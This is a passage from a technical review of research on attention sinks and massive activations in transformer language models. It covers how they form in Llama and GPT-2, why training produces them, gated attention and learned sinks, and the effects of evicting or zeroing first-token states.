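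$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As $\lambda$ increased, the token became a strong sink. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ instead did not have this effect. The network therefore seems to respond to how far the output lies from the average, not to its length.

Li and colleagues call this signal "variance" because the first position's output varies more from one random text to another. Distance from the average is probably a better description, because an MLP processes one vector at a time and can respond only to where that vector lies, not to variation across texts.

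First tokens are already distinguishable from later ones in the first layer. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found a single neuron in Llama 2's first MLP that perfectly separated the two groups. In Llama 3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues found that first-position states formed their own cluster in the first MLP after they subtracted the output of one attention head that obscured the cluster.

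### Making a sink in the middle of a text

If an undiluted output turns a token into a sink, a later token should also become one when it can't attend to earlier tokens. Li and colleagues changed the mask so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, and left the mask unchanged for all later tokens. The token at index 10 became a sink in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Kiya and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five models without a BOS token, forcing the 16th token to put all its attention on itself:

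| Model | Sink rate at the 16th position, normal | With attention only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing only three early layers produced sink rates of 90% to 93% of these values. Changing three middle or late layers had almost no effect, which is consistent with a circuit that operates near the start of the network.

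These models mark word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The angle of the first token's key seems to contribute little to the sink. When Kiya and colleagues gave that key the angle of a randomly chosen later position, the sink rate went from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama 2 7B and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2-7B, and no model showed a large drop. They changed only this key, so RoPE could still play some part through the queries.

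Forcing a token to attend to itself concentrates attention on one position and keeps the output from being diluted by different value vectors. A text that repeats a single word separates these effects, because all its value vectors are the same and their average equals any one of them, even when attention is spread widely. In Llama 3.2-3B, such texts produced massive activations at every position, so the mechanism was active throughout the text even though no token counted as a sink. The absence of sinks is consistent with the sink rate of zero that Gu and colleagues measured on repeated tokens.

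Kiya and colleagues then inserted one different word. When it came second, Llama 3.2-3B had a sink rate of 80% at the first position, and the massive activations subsided after the inserted word. When it came third, after two identical tokens, the first token's sink rate was 69% at the usual threshold of 0.3 but only 2% at 0.5, as expected if the two tokens shared the attention.

The results were similar in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B but much weaker in Mistral, where the sink rate reached at most 16%. In Pythia the sink rate stayed below 1%, although forcing a token to attend to itself had worked well in that model. An undiluted output apparently does not fully explain how sinks form in Pythia.

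Long repetitions can have this effect even after a BOS token and ordinary text. Yona and colleagues proved that as a word is repeated more times, its final hidden state approaches the state it would have if it stood alone. In Llama 2, 500 repetitions were enough to show this in the first attention layer. The repeated words then activated the same MLP neurons as the first token and acquired similarly large hidden states. When the researchers set these neurons' output to zero, the hidden states shrank at both the BOS token and the repeated words.

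Peng and colleagues used repetition for another purpose, to compare the BOS token with an ordinary word as a sink. They repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the model's prediction loss on the rest of the text, where lower is better:

| Model | BOS token, once | BOS token, eight times | First word, once | First word, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
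| Llama 3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.44 |

Repeating the BOS token did more harm than repeating a word. They conclude from this that a sink based on position is a more stable, content-free reference than one based on the BOS token. This is weak evidence, because words repeat in ordinary text, while eight BOS tokens in a row probably never occurred in training. Both Llama models predicted better with a single BOS token than with none.

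More surprisingly, Mistral's loss was slightly lower without the BOS token, even though it had almost no sink at the first position. These texts had at most 64 tokens, so longer texts might give a different result.

### How an MLP produces a massive activation

Most recent open models use SwiGLU MLPs. Each neuron computes two dot products with the same input vector, passes one through the SiLU function, and multiplies the two results. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. If both dot products respond to the same direction in the input, the neuron's output grows roughly with the square of the input along that direction.

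Sun and colleagues found this arrangement in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. Each number in a hidden state is called a channel, and only a few channels have massive activations. For such a channel $k$, the MLP's output is approximately

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction that all of these channels share. A token whose state points along $s$ therefore triggers all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token's attention output depends only on its own state, through the same linear map in every prompt, and training has shaped that map so that the result points along $s$.

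Li and colleagues traced much of the effect in Llama 2 7B to neuron 7890 in the same MLP. It has unusually large input weights, and the first token activates it far more strongly than other tokens do. Its output goes mostly into a few channels, such as channel 2533. The identification is fairly secure because Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, used a different method and also found neuron 7890, as one of two that dominate the output.

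Mao and colleagues argue that a single input channel controls the whole effect, channel 894 in Llama 3.2-1B. In one example of five random tokens, this channel's value going into the second layer's MLP was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. When they gave this MLP random vectors as input, the output had massive activations if the largest number was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two other channels.

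However, their main intervention suggests that "controls" is too strong a word. In ten sentences, they overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured the attention to that token in the next layer. With values of −7.5 or lower, average attention fell from 0.89 to 0.46. With any value of −2.5 or above, a range that includes the values they had recorded at ordinary tokens, it stayed near 0.89. Since an ordinary value in this channel did not weaken the sink, something else about the first token's state must help sustain it.

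Mao and colleagues also dispute Sun and colleagues' assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. They checked six models and found this roughly true only for Llama 2 7B. Their own derivation does not need the assumption and also predicts growth with the square of the input, so the disagreement matters little for the overall picture.

The layer where this happens varies by model. It is the second layer in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2-1B, the fifth of 64 in QwQ-32B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations appeared at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and the sink at layer 8. The MLP was the main cause, but the normalization step before it also boosted the first token more than the others. So only some transformers have a circuit that completes its work in two layers.

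Once the large values are in the residual stream, the middle layers hardly change them. According to Sun and colleagues, one or a few layers near the end of the network cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

### From a large activation to a fixed key

Massive activations affect attention through normalization. Before each attention layer, these models divide the hidden state $x$ by its root-mean-square size $r(x)$, a step called RMSNorm. If one channel is enormous, $r(x)$ is enormous too, and the division shrinks all the other channels to nearly zero.

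In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues found that channel 2533 had a value of 1.26 at the first token after normalization, while the mean absolute value across channels was 0.0048. The first token's key therefore depends almost entirely on the head's key weights for that channel, so it is nearly the same for every text. A head has a sink if its queries tend to point towards this key. Sun and colleagues found that in heads without a sink, the queries are about as close to other tokens' keys as to the first token's.

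A large hidden state also keeps its direction more easily during training. If an update changes it by a small amount $\delta$, then to a first approximation

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $x$. The larger the hidden state, the less its direction moves. Peng and colleagues suggest that this gives the heads a stable target while the rest of the network is still changing.

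After the large values appear, the first position carries little usable information about its own token. In Llama 3.1-8B without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues found that its hidden states pointed in almost the same direction across 1,024 texts after only two layers. Shi and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B from layer 7 on, although the first token was an ordinary word that differed from text to text. The causal mask already limits the first position to information about its own token. These results rule out a summary store there more firmly, because little information even about that token is available to later layers. They fit the first position being a resting place for attention, or a constant that has the same effect in every text.

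This implies that the first turn-opening token in a Qwen chat prompt should become the sink simply because it comes first. Later copies aren't in that position, so they could still act as control signals or summary stores.

Massive activations are a common way to make a sink but not a necessary one. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each:

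| Version | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each attention layer and MLP | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| MLPs replaced by single linear layers | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| MLPs replaced by more attention layers | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |

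The third version had the smallest activations of the five and a higher sink rate than the standard model. The last two show that even the MLP isn't needed, since linear and attention layers can build up large values over many layers.

### Training models to form the sink earlier

Peng and colleagues used their account to design two changes to training. The first removes the prediction loss at the BOS position so that it doesn't interfere with the sink there. The second reserves 16 channels of the hidden state for the first position. At every layer, it sets the other channels to zero at the first position and the reserved channels to zero at all later positions. This gives the first position a distinctive state from the start, so the network doesn't need massive activations to create one.

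They compared both with a standard model and with gated attention, which lets each head reduce its own output. The scores are averages over five benchmark tasks:

| Training | Sink rate, 20 billion tokens | Score, 20 billion tokens | Score, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 52.26 | 61.58 |
| No loss at the BOS position | 51% | 53.93 | 61.18 |
| Reserved channels | about 71% | 54.60 | 61.12 (61.90 with 32 channels) |
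| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.55 | 61.56 |

With 20 billion training tokens, reserving channels raised the average score by 1.9 to 2.3 points across all three learning rates tested, and dropping the loss raised it by 0.5 to 1.7. With 100 billion tokens, the gains nearly vanished. The standard model's score ranged from 61.43 to 61.90 over its last three checkpoints, varying about as much as the methods differed from each other. At the final checkpoint, all the modified models still beat the standard model on two tasks, by 0.1 to 0.8 points at choosing the right continuation of a passage and by 0.4 to 2.3 points at predicting a passage's last word. The averages leave out this last task, which is the sixth.

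Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early is good for a model, but their results don't show this clearly. Gated attention formed almost no sink but did as well as reserved channels. Among the standard models, the best score came at the learning rate with the lowest sink rate, 33%. The experiment does support their account of the mechanism, because reserving channels produced a stronger sink with much smaller hidden states.

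### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 can identify the first position without attention because it adds a different learned vector to the token at each position. Its queries also include a learned constant, the query bias $b$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ therefore contains the term $b \cdot k_j$, which doesn't depend on the text at position $i$. If this term is large for one key, every position attends to that token by default.

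Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed that this happens in the smallest GPT-2 model. The first layer's MLP turns the first position's vector into a few massive activations, and the key matrices convert these into keys that align with the query bias. They tested each part on 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, and measured how much attention the first position received from the second half of the text:

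| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Swap the two positions' signals after the first MLP has processed them | 3.5% |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 55.7% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Skip all the MLPs | 28.3% |
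| Zero the key weights for the three channels with massive activations | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 56.3% |

The third row conflicts most with the account for Llama. When the first token is given the second position's vector, it still attends only to itself and its attention output is undiluted, but the sink nearly disappears. So in GPT-2, an undiluted output is not enough to produce a sink.

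The two circuits have a similar second half, in which an early MLP writes a few very large values and later layers turn them into a key that attracts most queries. They differ in how the network recognizes the first position. Llama relies on the effect of the causal mask or on the BOS token, Mistral mostly on the BOS token, and GPT-2 on a position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without MLPs and without any position encoding, so no single part is necessary in every model. A method that removes the sink from one model may therefore fail in another.

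*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) follows the eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models that mix linear-attention and full-attention layers in different ratios. When full-attention layers are rare, large activations appear just before each one. As these layers become more frequent, from one for every 24 linear layers to one for every three, the separate spikes merge into a plateau like that of an ordinary transformer. This pattern suggests that the large activations serve the full-attention layers in particular.

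In that example, the large activations appeared mainly at the first word and the first full stop, so the network can treat a structural token in the middle of a text like the first position. Sun and colleagues explain that in Llama 2 7B, normalization makes the vectors of full stops and newlines unusually large in the early layers, so many heads attend from such a token mostly to itself. Its output then stays nearly undiluted by other tokens, and the MLP amplifies it as if the token came first. Kiya and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural sinks in the middle of a text arise this way.

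If a full stop that becomes a sink also develops massive activations, it would be a poor place to store a summary in the middle layers, because normalization hides almost everything else in its representation. But unlike the first token, the full stop can attend to earlier text, and information from that text may still be present in its other channels. Late layers cancel the massive activations, so this information could become readable again near the end of the network.

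## Why training produces sinks

The next-token prediction objective has no term for sinks, yet they form in nearly every standard transformer, even a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters that Gu and colleagues measured. The circuits in Llama and GPT-2 show how a network builds a sink, but not why a sink is useful. The two main proposals are that a sink slows the mixing of information between tokens, and that softmax gives a head no better way to add nothing to a token's representation. Both could be true, but they differ on when a sink should form and what could replace it.

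### Slowing the mixing of tokens

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues describe how the averaging in attention makes tokens' hidden states more alike over many layers, until they are hard to tell apart. They call this over-mixing. In simplified transformers without MLPs or residual connections, the differences between states shrink exponentially with depth.

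A small example shows how a sink could help keep tokens distinct. Suppose each layer adds the attention output to the states of two tokens, A and B. A can attend only to itself, and B splits its attention equally between A and itself. In each layer, A's state doubles, while the difference between the two states grows by only half. Relative to A's state, the difference falls to 75% of its previous value in each layer and to about 6% of its original value after ten layers. If a sink with a value of zero comes before A and B and receives 90% of each token's attention, the relative difference falls to about 95% of its previous value in each layer, and about 63% of it is left after ten.

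For a real transformer, Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a change to token $i$'s input can affect token $j$'s state after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}$$

Here $C$ is the most that any layer can magnify a change. Each path runs from token $i$ to token $j$ with one step per layer, and each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention that all heads give to that step, plus a small term for staying in place. Attention to a sink takes weight away from the paths between words, so the limit falls. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although they also depend on the tokens. It gives only an upper limit, so a model could stay well below that limit without a sink.

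Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The change affected the other tokens' hidden states fairly little when the BOS token was present, but without that token it spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. They also asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The final hidden states stayed further from their common average when the prompt had a BOS token.

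These results fit the over-mixing account, but the test can't show that over-mixing is why training produced the sink. A model that predicts badly because its input is unfamiliar might also spread its attention more widely.

### Model size, text length and a fixed BOS token

If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models, which have more layers and heads to mix with. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the BOS token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8B model, 73% of 5,120 in the 70B model and 78% of 16,128 in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold of 0.3 and found a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family. The threshold may explain the difference, since nearly every head in Llama 3-8B already passes 0.3.

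Sinks should also be stronger in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with text lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The model trained on 128-token texts had almost no sink, while those trained on longer texts had much stronger ones, although the losses were similar.

Sun and colleagues got a different result with 7-billion-parameter models and 20 times as much training text. Their sink rate changed little with maximum length, from 42.1% at 256 to 46.0% at 4,096. It did depend on whether training included predictions early in a text. The sink rate fell to 8.0% when they computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120, and to 5.8% at positions 2,048 to 6,144. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.1 and 10.0 for these two models and 10.1 for the standard model, which had the same number of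 predicted positions.

Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. Heads with a sink otherwise attend mostly to nearby words, and the first token receives the attention that would go to distant words. This seems to conflict with the idea that models need sinks more as text gets longer. The small models may have shown such a trend because their training ended early, while sinks were still forming at different speeds.

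Barbero and colleagues also varied the role of the BOS token in training. Models usually train on sequences packed with several documents, so a BOS token may stand before each document, only at the very start, or nowhere. In some runs a mask also kept tokens from attending to other documents:

| Training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS token | text | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
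| BOS always first | text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Documents masked, no BOS | text | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Documents masked, BOS before each | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Documents masked, BOS before each | text | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Documents masked, BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Documents masked, BOS always first | text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A model trained with a BOS token always in first position forms no sink and predicts very badly when that token is missing. If a model was trained without BOS tokens, it uses whatever token comes first as its sink.

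Among the runs with masked documents, the loss was 2.67 whether the sink rate was 28% or 91%, so the table does not show that a stronger sink makes a better model. The losses above 7 may not come from the missing sink, since Mistral-7B predicted short texts slightly better without its BOS token and most of its sink.

### A task for which softmax needs a sink

The other proposal concerns single heads. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B's first layer that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector in the text, so the head adds very little.

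Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned this behavior into a task and proved that softmax attention needs a sink to solve it. The input is a BOS token followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a mark that makes it the trigger. At the trigger's position $j$, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the BOS token. Everywhere else it must output zero:

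$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The theorem says that if a single softmax layer makes a small enough error on its worst input, then at every position except the trigger it almost always gives nearly all its attention to the BOS token. The core of the proof needs only three tokens. Let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token into its contribution to the output:

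1. The BOS token attends only to itself and must output zero, so its own contribution is close to zero.
2. An ordinary token $z$ in second place must also output zero. Either it gives itself almost no attention, which makes the BOS token a sink, or $Vz$ is close to zero.
3. Suppose the BOS token is not a sink. Then $Vz$ is close to zero for a whole range of tokens, which includes two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in just one number of their content.
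4. Put the trigger $t$ after each of them. The correct outputs, $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, differ. But the layer has erased both $z$ and $z'$, so each of its outputs is roughly a multiple of $Vt$. If the difference between $z$ and $z'$ points in another direction, the layer can't get both right.

For longer texts, the full proof uses the fact that adding a token can only lower the softmax weights of the others. With several layers, the result guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position.

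Ran-Milo also proved that ReLU attention can solve the task with no attention to the BOS token. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. In small trained models, those with softmax put nearly all their attention on the BOS token wherever there was no trigger, while those with ReLU put almost none there. Their accuracy was similar.

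The theorem covers only models with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or residual connections, which leaves out most of a real transformer. An MLP could in principle cancel an unwanted average after the attention layer adds it. Two heads could also do this. One would always output the average, and the other would output its negative except at the trigger, where it would attend to the BOS token. This solves the task with heavy attention to the BOS token at only one position. The trained models with several heads and residual connections still formed sinks, although one head in a four-layer model did not. So training seems to find sinks easily, even where other solutions exist.

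It is also an assumption that real heads face this kind of task. The apostrophe head is a good example, and Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token in Wikipedia text. However, these two examples don't show how common such behavior is.

### Changing one part of training at a time

Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens each, and usually changed one thing per run. In the standard run, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and reached a rate of 18.18%, with a loss of 3.73. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened it, and batch size made no difference. When the researchers kept the number of steps the same but trained on much less text, no sink formed.

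Weight decay, which pulls the model's weights toward zero during training, had a stronger effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink rate from 18% to 41%, but the loss also rose, to 3.80, so a high sink rate does not guarantee good training. At 5, the sink disappeared and the loss was 5.24.

Changing the data moved the sink:

- With a random token in first place, the first token remained the sink, at 27%.
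- With random tokens in the first two places, the second token became the main sink, at 14%, compared with 2% for the first.
- With one fixed token always in second or third place, that token became the sink.

The researchers also trained a model without any loss on the first few tokens, and its sink could then appear on any of them. Training evidently doesn't need a particular token, or even the first position, to form a sink. It tends to settle on a token that says little about the text. We would expect this if the sink receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere, but it would be odd if the sink stored a summary of the text.

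Gu and colleagues then gave each head something else to attend to, or removed the need for the weights to sum to one:

| Change | Sink rate, first token | Sink rate, added part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 0.00% | 74.12% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in every head | 0.04% | 72.76% | 3.72 |
| Learned key with a value of zero | 0.00% | 73.34% | 3.72 |
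| Learned value only | 17.53% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to one | 0.44% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights sum to one | 30.24% | – | 3.74 |

In the fourth row, the added key has a value of exactly zero, so it can't store or contribute anything, yet the sink moved to it completely and the loss did not rise. When the added key had a large fixed value instead, most of the sink returned to the first token. Heads apparently use the added key only if attending to it has little effect on their output.

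In the two sigmoid rows, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax to test its role. Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight between zero and one, independently of the others, and no sink forms. If the weights are then rescaled to sum to one, the sink returns. In the version without rescaling, they rescaled the weights only afterwards, to measure the sink rate. At one billion parameters, this version lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

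GPT-OSS uses an even simpler substitute, a learned sink that adds $e^s$ to each head's softmax denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Miller's 2023 proposal to add a constant 1, which is the same as setting $s$ to zero.

Although $s$ is the same for every text, its effect depends on how the tokens score. Suppose $s$ is zero and 100 tokens all score −5. The learned term then takes 60% of the weight. If one of the tokens scores 5 instead, the term's share falls to under 1%. A constant $s$ can therefore greatly reduce a head's output when no token matches and barely affect it when one does.

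### Gates that do the same job

A sink with a value of zero works like a volume control. If it receives the weight $a_s$, the head's output is

$$o = (1 - a_s)\,\hat o$$

where $\hat o$ is the average that the head would output if it shared its attention among the other tokens only. A gate does this directly, with a factor that it computes from the current token's hidden state.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested about 30 versions. Their main models had 15 billion parameters, with 2.5 billion active per token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. A gate on every component of every head's output lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same number of additional parameters for extra heads instead lowered it only to 5.953. One gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792. The sink nearly vanished,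 and in one layer the first token's share of attention was 4% instead of 83%.

Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them.

The missing sink does not explain the whole gain, because a gate also adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one, which lets a head compute more. When the researchers added the gate's output to the head's output instead of multiplying, the gate could not scale down the head's output in the same way, but perplexity still fell to 5.821.

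Sun and colleagues asked what a gate must be able to do to replace a sink. They trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with gates that depended on different things:

| Gate | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per channel, set by the current hidden state | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head, set by the current hidden state | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One for all heads, set by the current hidden state | 31.2% | 10.2 |
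| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Set by the token's position | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Set by the token's initial embedding | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Gates removed most of the sink only when they could respond to the context and act on each head separately. This is strong evidence that the sink lets a model turn individual heads up or down depending on the text.

If the model only had to limit the total amount of mixing at a position, a single gate for all heads should have removed much of the sink, but it left two thirds in place. Over-mixing could still partly explain why turning heads down helps.

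### Whether a model needs what the sink does

Gated models predict as well or better with almost no sink, so a model does not need a token to serve as one. Showing that a model needs what a sink does would require removing both the sink and any substitute, then checking whether the model gets worse.

The closest attempt is by Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, a follow-up to the work on gates. They propose that sinks and other extreme values serve mainly to rescale everything else, because softmax and the normalization layers divide by a total that the extreme values dominate. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and capped the values in the residual stream:

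| Model | Cap on hidden-state values | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 1.964 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard | 100 or 10 | training failed |
| Gated attention | none | 1.957 |
| Gated attention | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention | 10 | 1.960 |

A tight cap made training impossible without gates but did little harm with them. This suggests that a model needs some way to scale its attention output, and that a gate can provide one.

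However, capping hidden-state values does not necessarily remove the sink. Sun and colleagues trained a model whose largest activation was only 92, yet it had a sink rate of 42.0% and a perplexity of 10.0. The cap may therefore have disrupted training in some other way. The two groups also disagree about the effect of replacing normalization layers with a bounded function. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised the loss to 2.216 and required a much lower learning rate. Adding gates to the attention layers lowered the loss to 2.041, and adding more gates after each bounded function lowered it to 1.969. Sun and colleagues saw no harm from such a function, even without gates.

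The models that Sun and colleagues trained only on late positions are a more direct exception. They had no gates and not much of a sink, but predicted as well as the standard model. Perhaps they reduced the output of heads in some other way, or perhaps heads that always have a long text to attend to rarely need their output reduced. In either case, the need for a sink seems to depend on the training data and not only on softmax.

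Some evidence links sinks to better models. When Sun and colleagues raised the learning rate from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$, the sink rate rose from 18.6% to 51.5% and perplexity fell from 11.8 to 10.0. Doubling the training text gave a sink rate of 63.3% and a perplexity of 9.5. Increasing the head size from 8 to 128 components raised the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0% and lowered perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1. They explain that a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

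This pattern has exceptions. Keeping the learning rate high until the end of training raised the sink rate to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7. The best of the standard models that Peng and colleagues trained had the lowest sink rate. More importantly, all these comparisons are between models without gates. A well-trained model of this kind has learned to use sinks to reduce the output of its attention heads. The sink rate is then a sign of successful training, and raising it by other means does not necessarily improve the model.

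Barbero and colleagues make the stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning to use long texts well. Results from gated attention contradict this, since the gated models of Qiu and colleagues (2025) gained more than 10 points on RULER, a test of long-text abilities, with texts longer than those in training. These results are still consistent with the weaker claim that a model has to limit mixing somehow, and that a gate is one way to do it.

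### Gates and learned sinks in released models

Several open-weight models use these substitutes. Qwen3-Next and the later Qwen3.5 have gated attention. GPT-OSS has a learned sink term, and so does MiMo-V2-Flash, according to Su and colleagues. Others keep standard softmax attention. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found ordinary sinks and massive activations in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-Next the sinks were weaker and no activation exceeded 38.5, whereas the first token in Qwen3-235B had values above 1,000. A result about the first token in Llama may therefore not hold for a newer model, even one from a family whose earlier models had strong sinks.

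The first token's role in GPT-OSS is less clear. Qiu and colleagues (2026) averaged over all layers and found neither a sink nor massive activations on real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the learned term has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to its output. The paper suggests that GPT-OSS still uses massive activations at the first token for this purpose. In its plots for the 20B model, the sink grows and shrinks between layers, as layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to a short window.

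Averaging over all layers would partly hide such a pattern, but probably wouldn't hide a strong one. Park and colleagues measured a sink rate of 3% on long texts. All of those sinks were in the layers without a window, so at most about 6% of the heads in those layers had a sink. The first token may matter more in short texts, where every layer can still attend to it.

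## Deleting, freezing and adding tokens without content

A BOS token at the start of every prompt can't store anything about the prompt, because the causal mask keeps its state the same each time. Only the amount of attention it receives can vary. It can still add a constant to other tokens' states, as a bias term does in a simpler network, and it can draw attention away from the rest of the text. A newline or dot after the question can store information about the prompt, because the mask lets it attend to earlier tokens.

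### Evicting the first tokens

While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. On long texts, software can save memory by keeping only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 in the cache:

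| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First four and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four newlines instead of the first four, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Newlines worked almost as well as the book's first four tokens, so the model did not need the information those tokens contained. StreamingLLM is based on keeping the first few tokens, and it let several models process 4 million tokens without breaking down.

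The oldest token left in the cache does not become the new sink, probably because the model computed its key while it could still attend to earlier text. The token therefore never had the undiluted attention output that turns a first token into a sink. A slower method that recomputes the recent tokens from scratch for every new word supports this explanation. Recomputing makes the oldest of them a true first token, and the method's perplexity was close to StreamingLLM's even though it kept nothing from the start of the book.

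Evicting the initial tokens raised perplexity from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from 12 to 22 in Pythia-12B, but from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama 2 7B. Keeping one initial token was enough to restore the first two models, while Llama 2 7B needed about four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's training data. Its developers added the BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

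To test this, they trained small models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a learned token at the start of every text. That model needed to keep only this token to reach a perplexity of 18.01, while a standard model that kept its first four tokens reached 18.05. The learned token hardly improved prediction, but the model came to depend on it. Without any initial tokens, its perplexity was 1,235, while the standard model's was only 28.

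### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Eviction removes a token's key and value together. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, made a much smaller change to Llama 2 7B. They overwrote the massive activations at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, in the layer where these values first appear. This changed at most four numbers.

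Setting the massive activations to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing each massive activation with its mean over 100 other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these values to be large, but they can stay the same from text to text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text, with a BOS token at the start:

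| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
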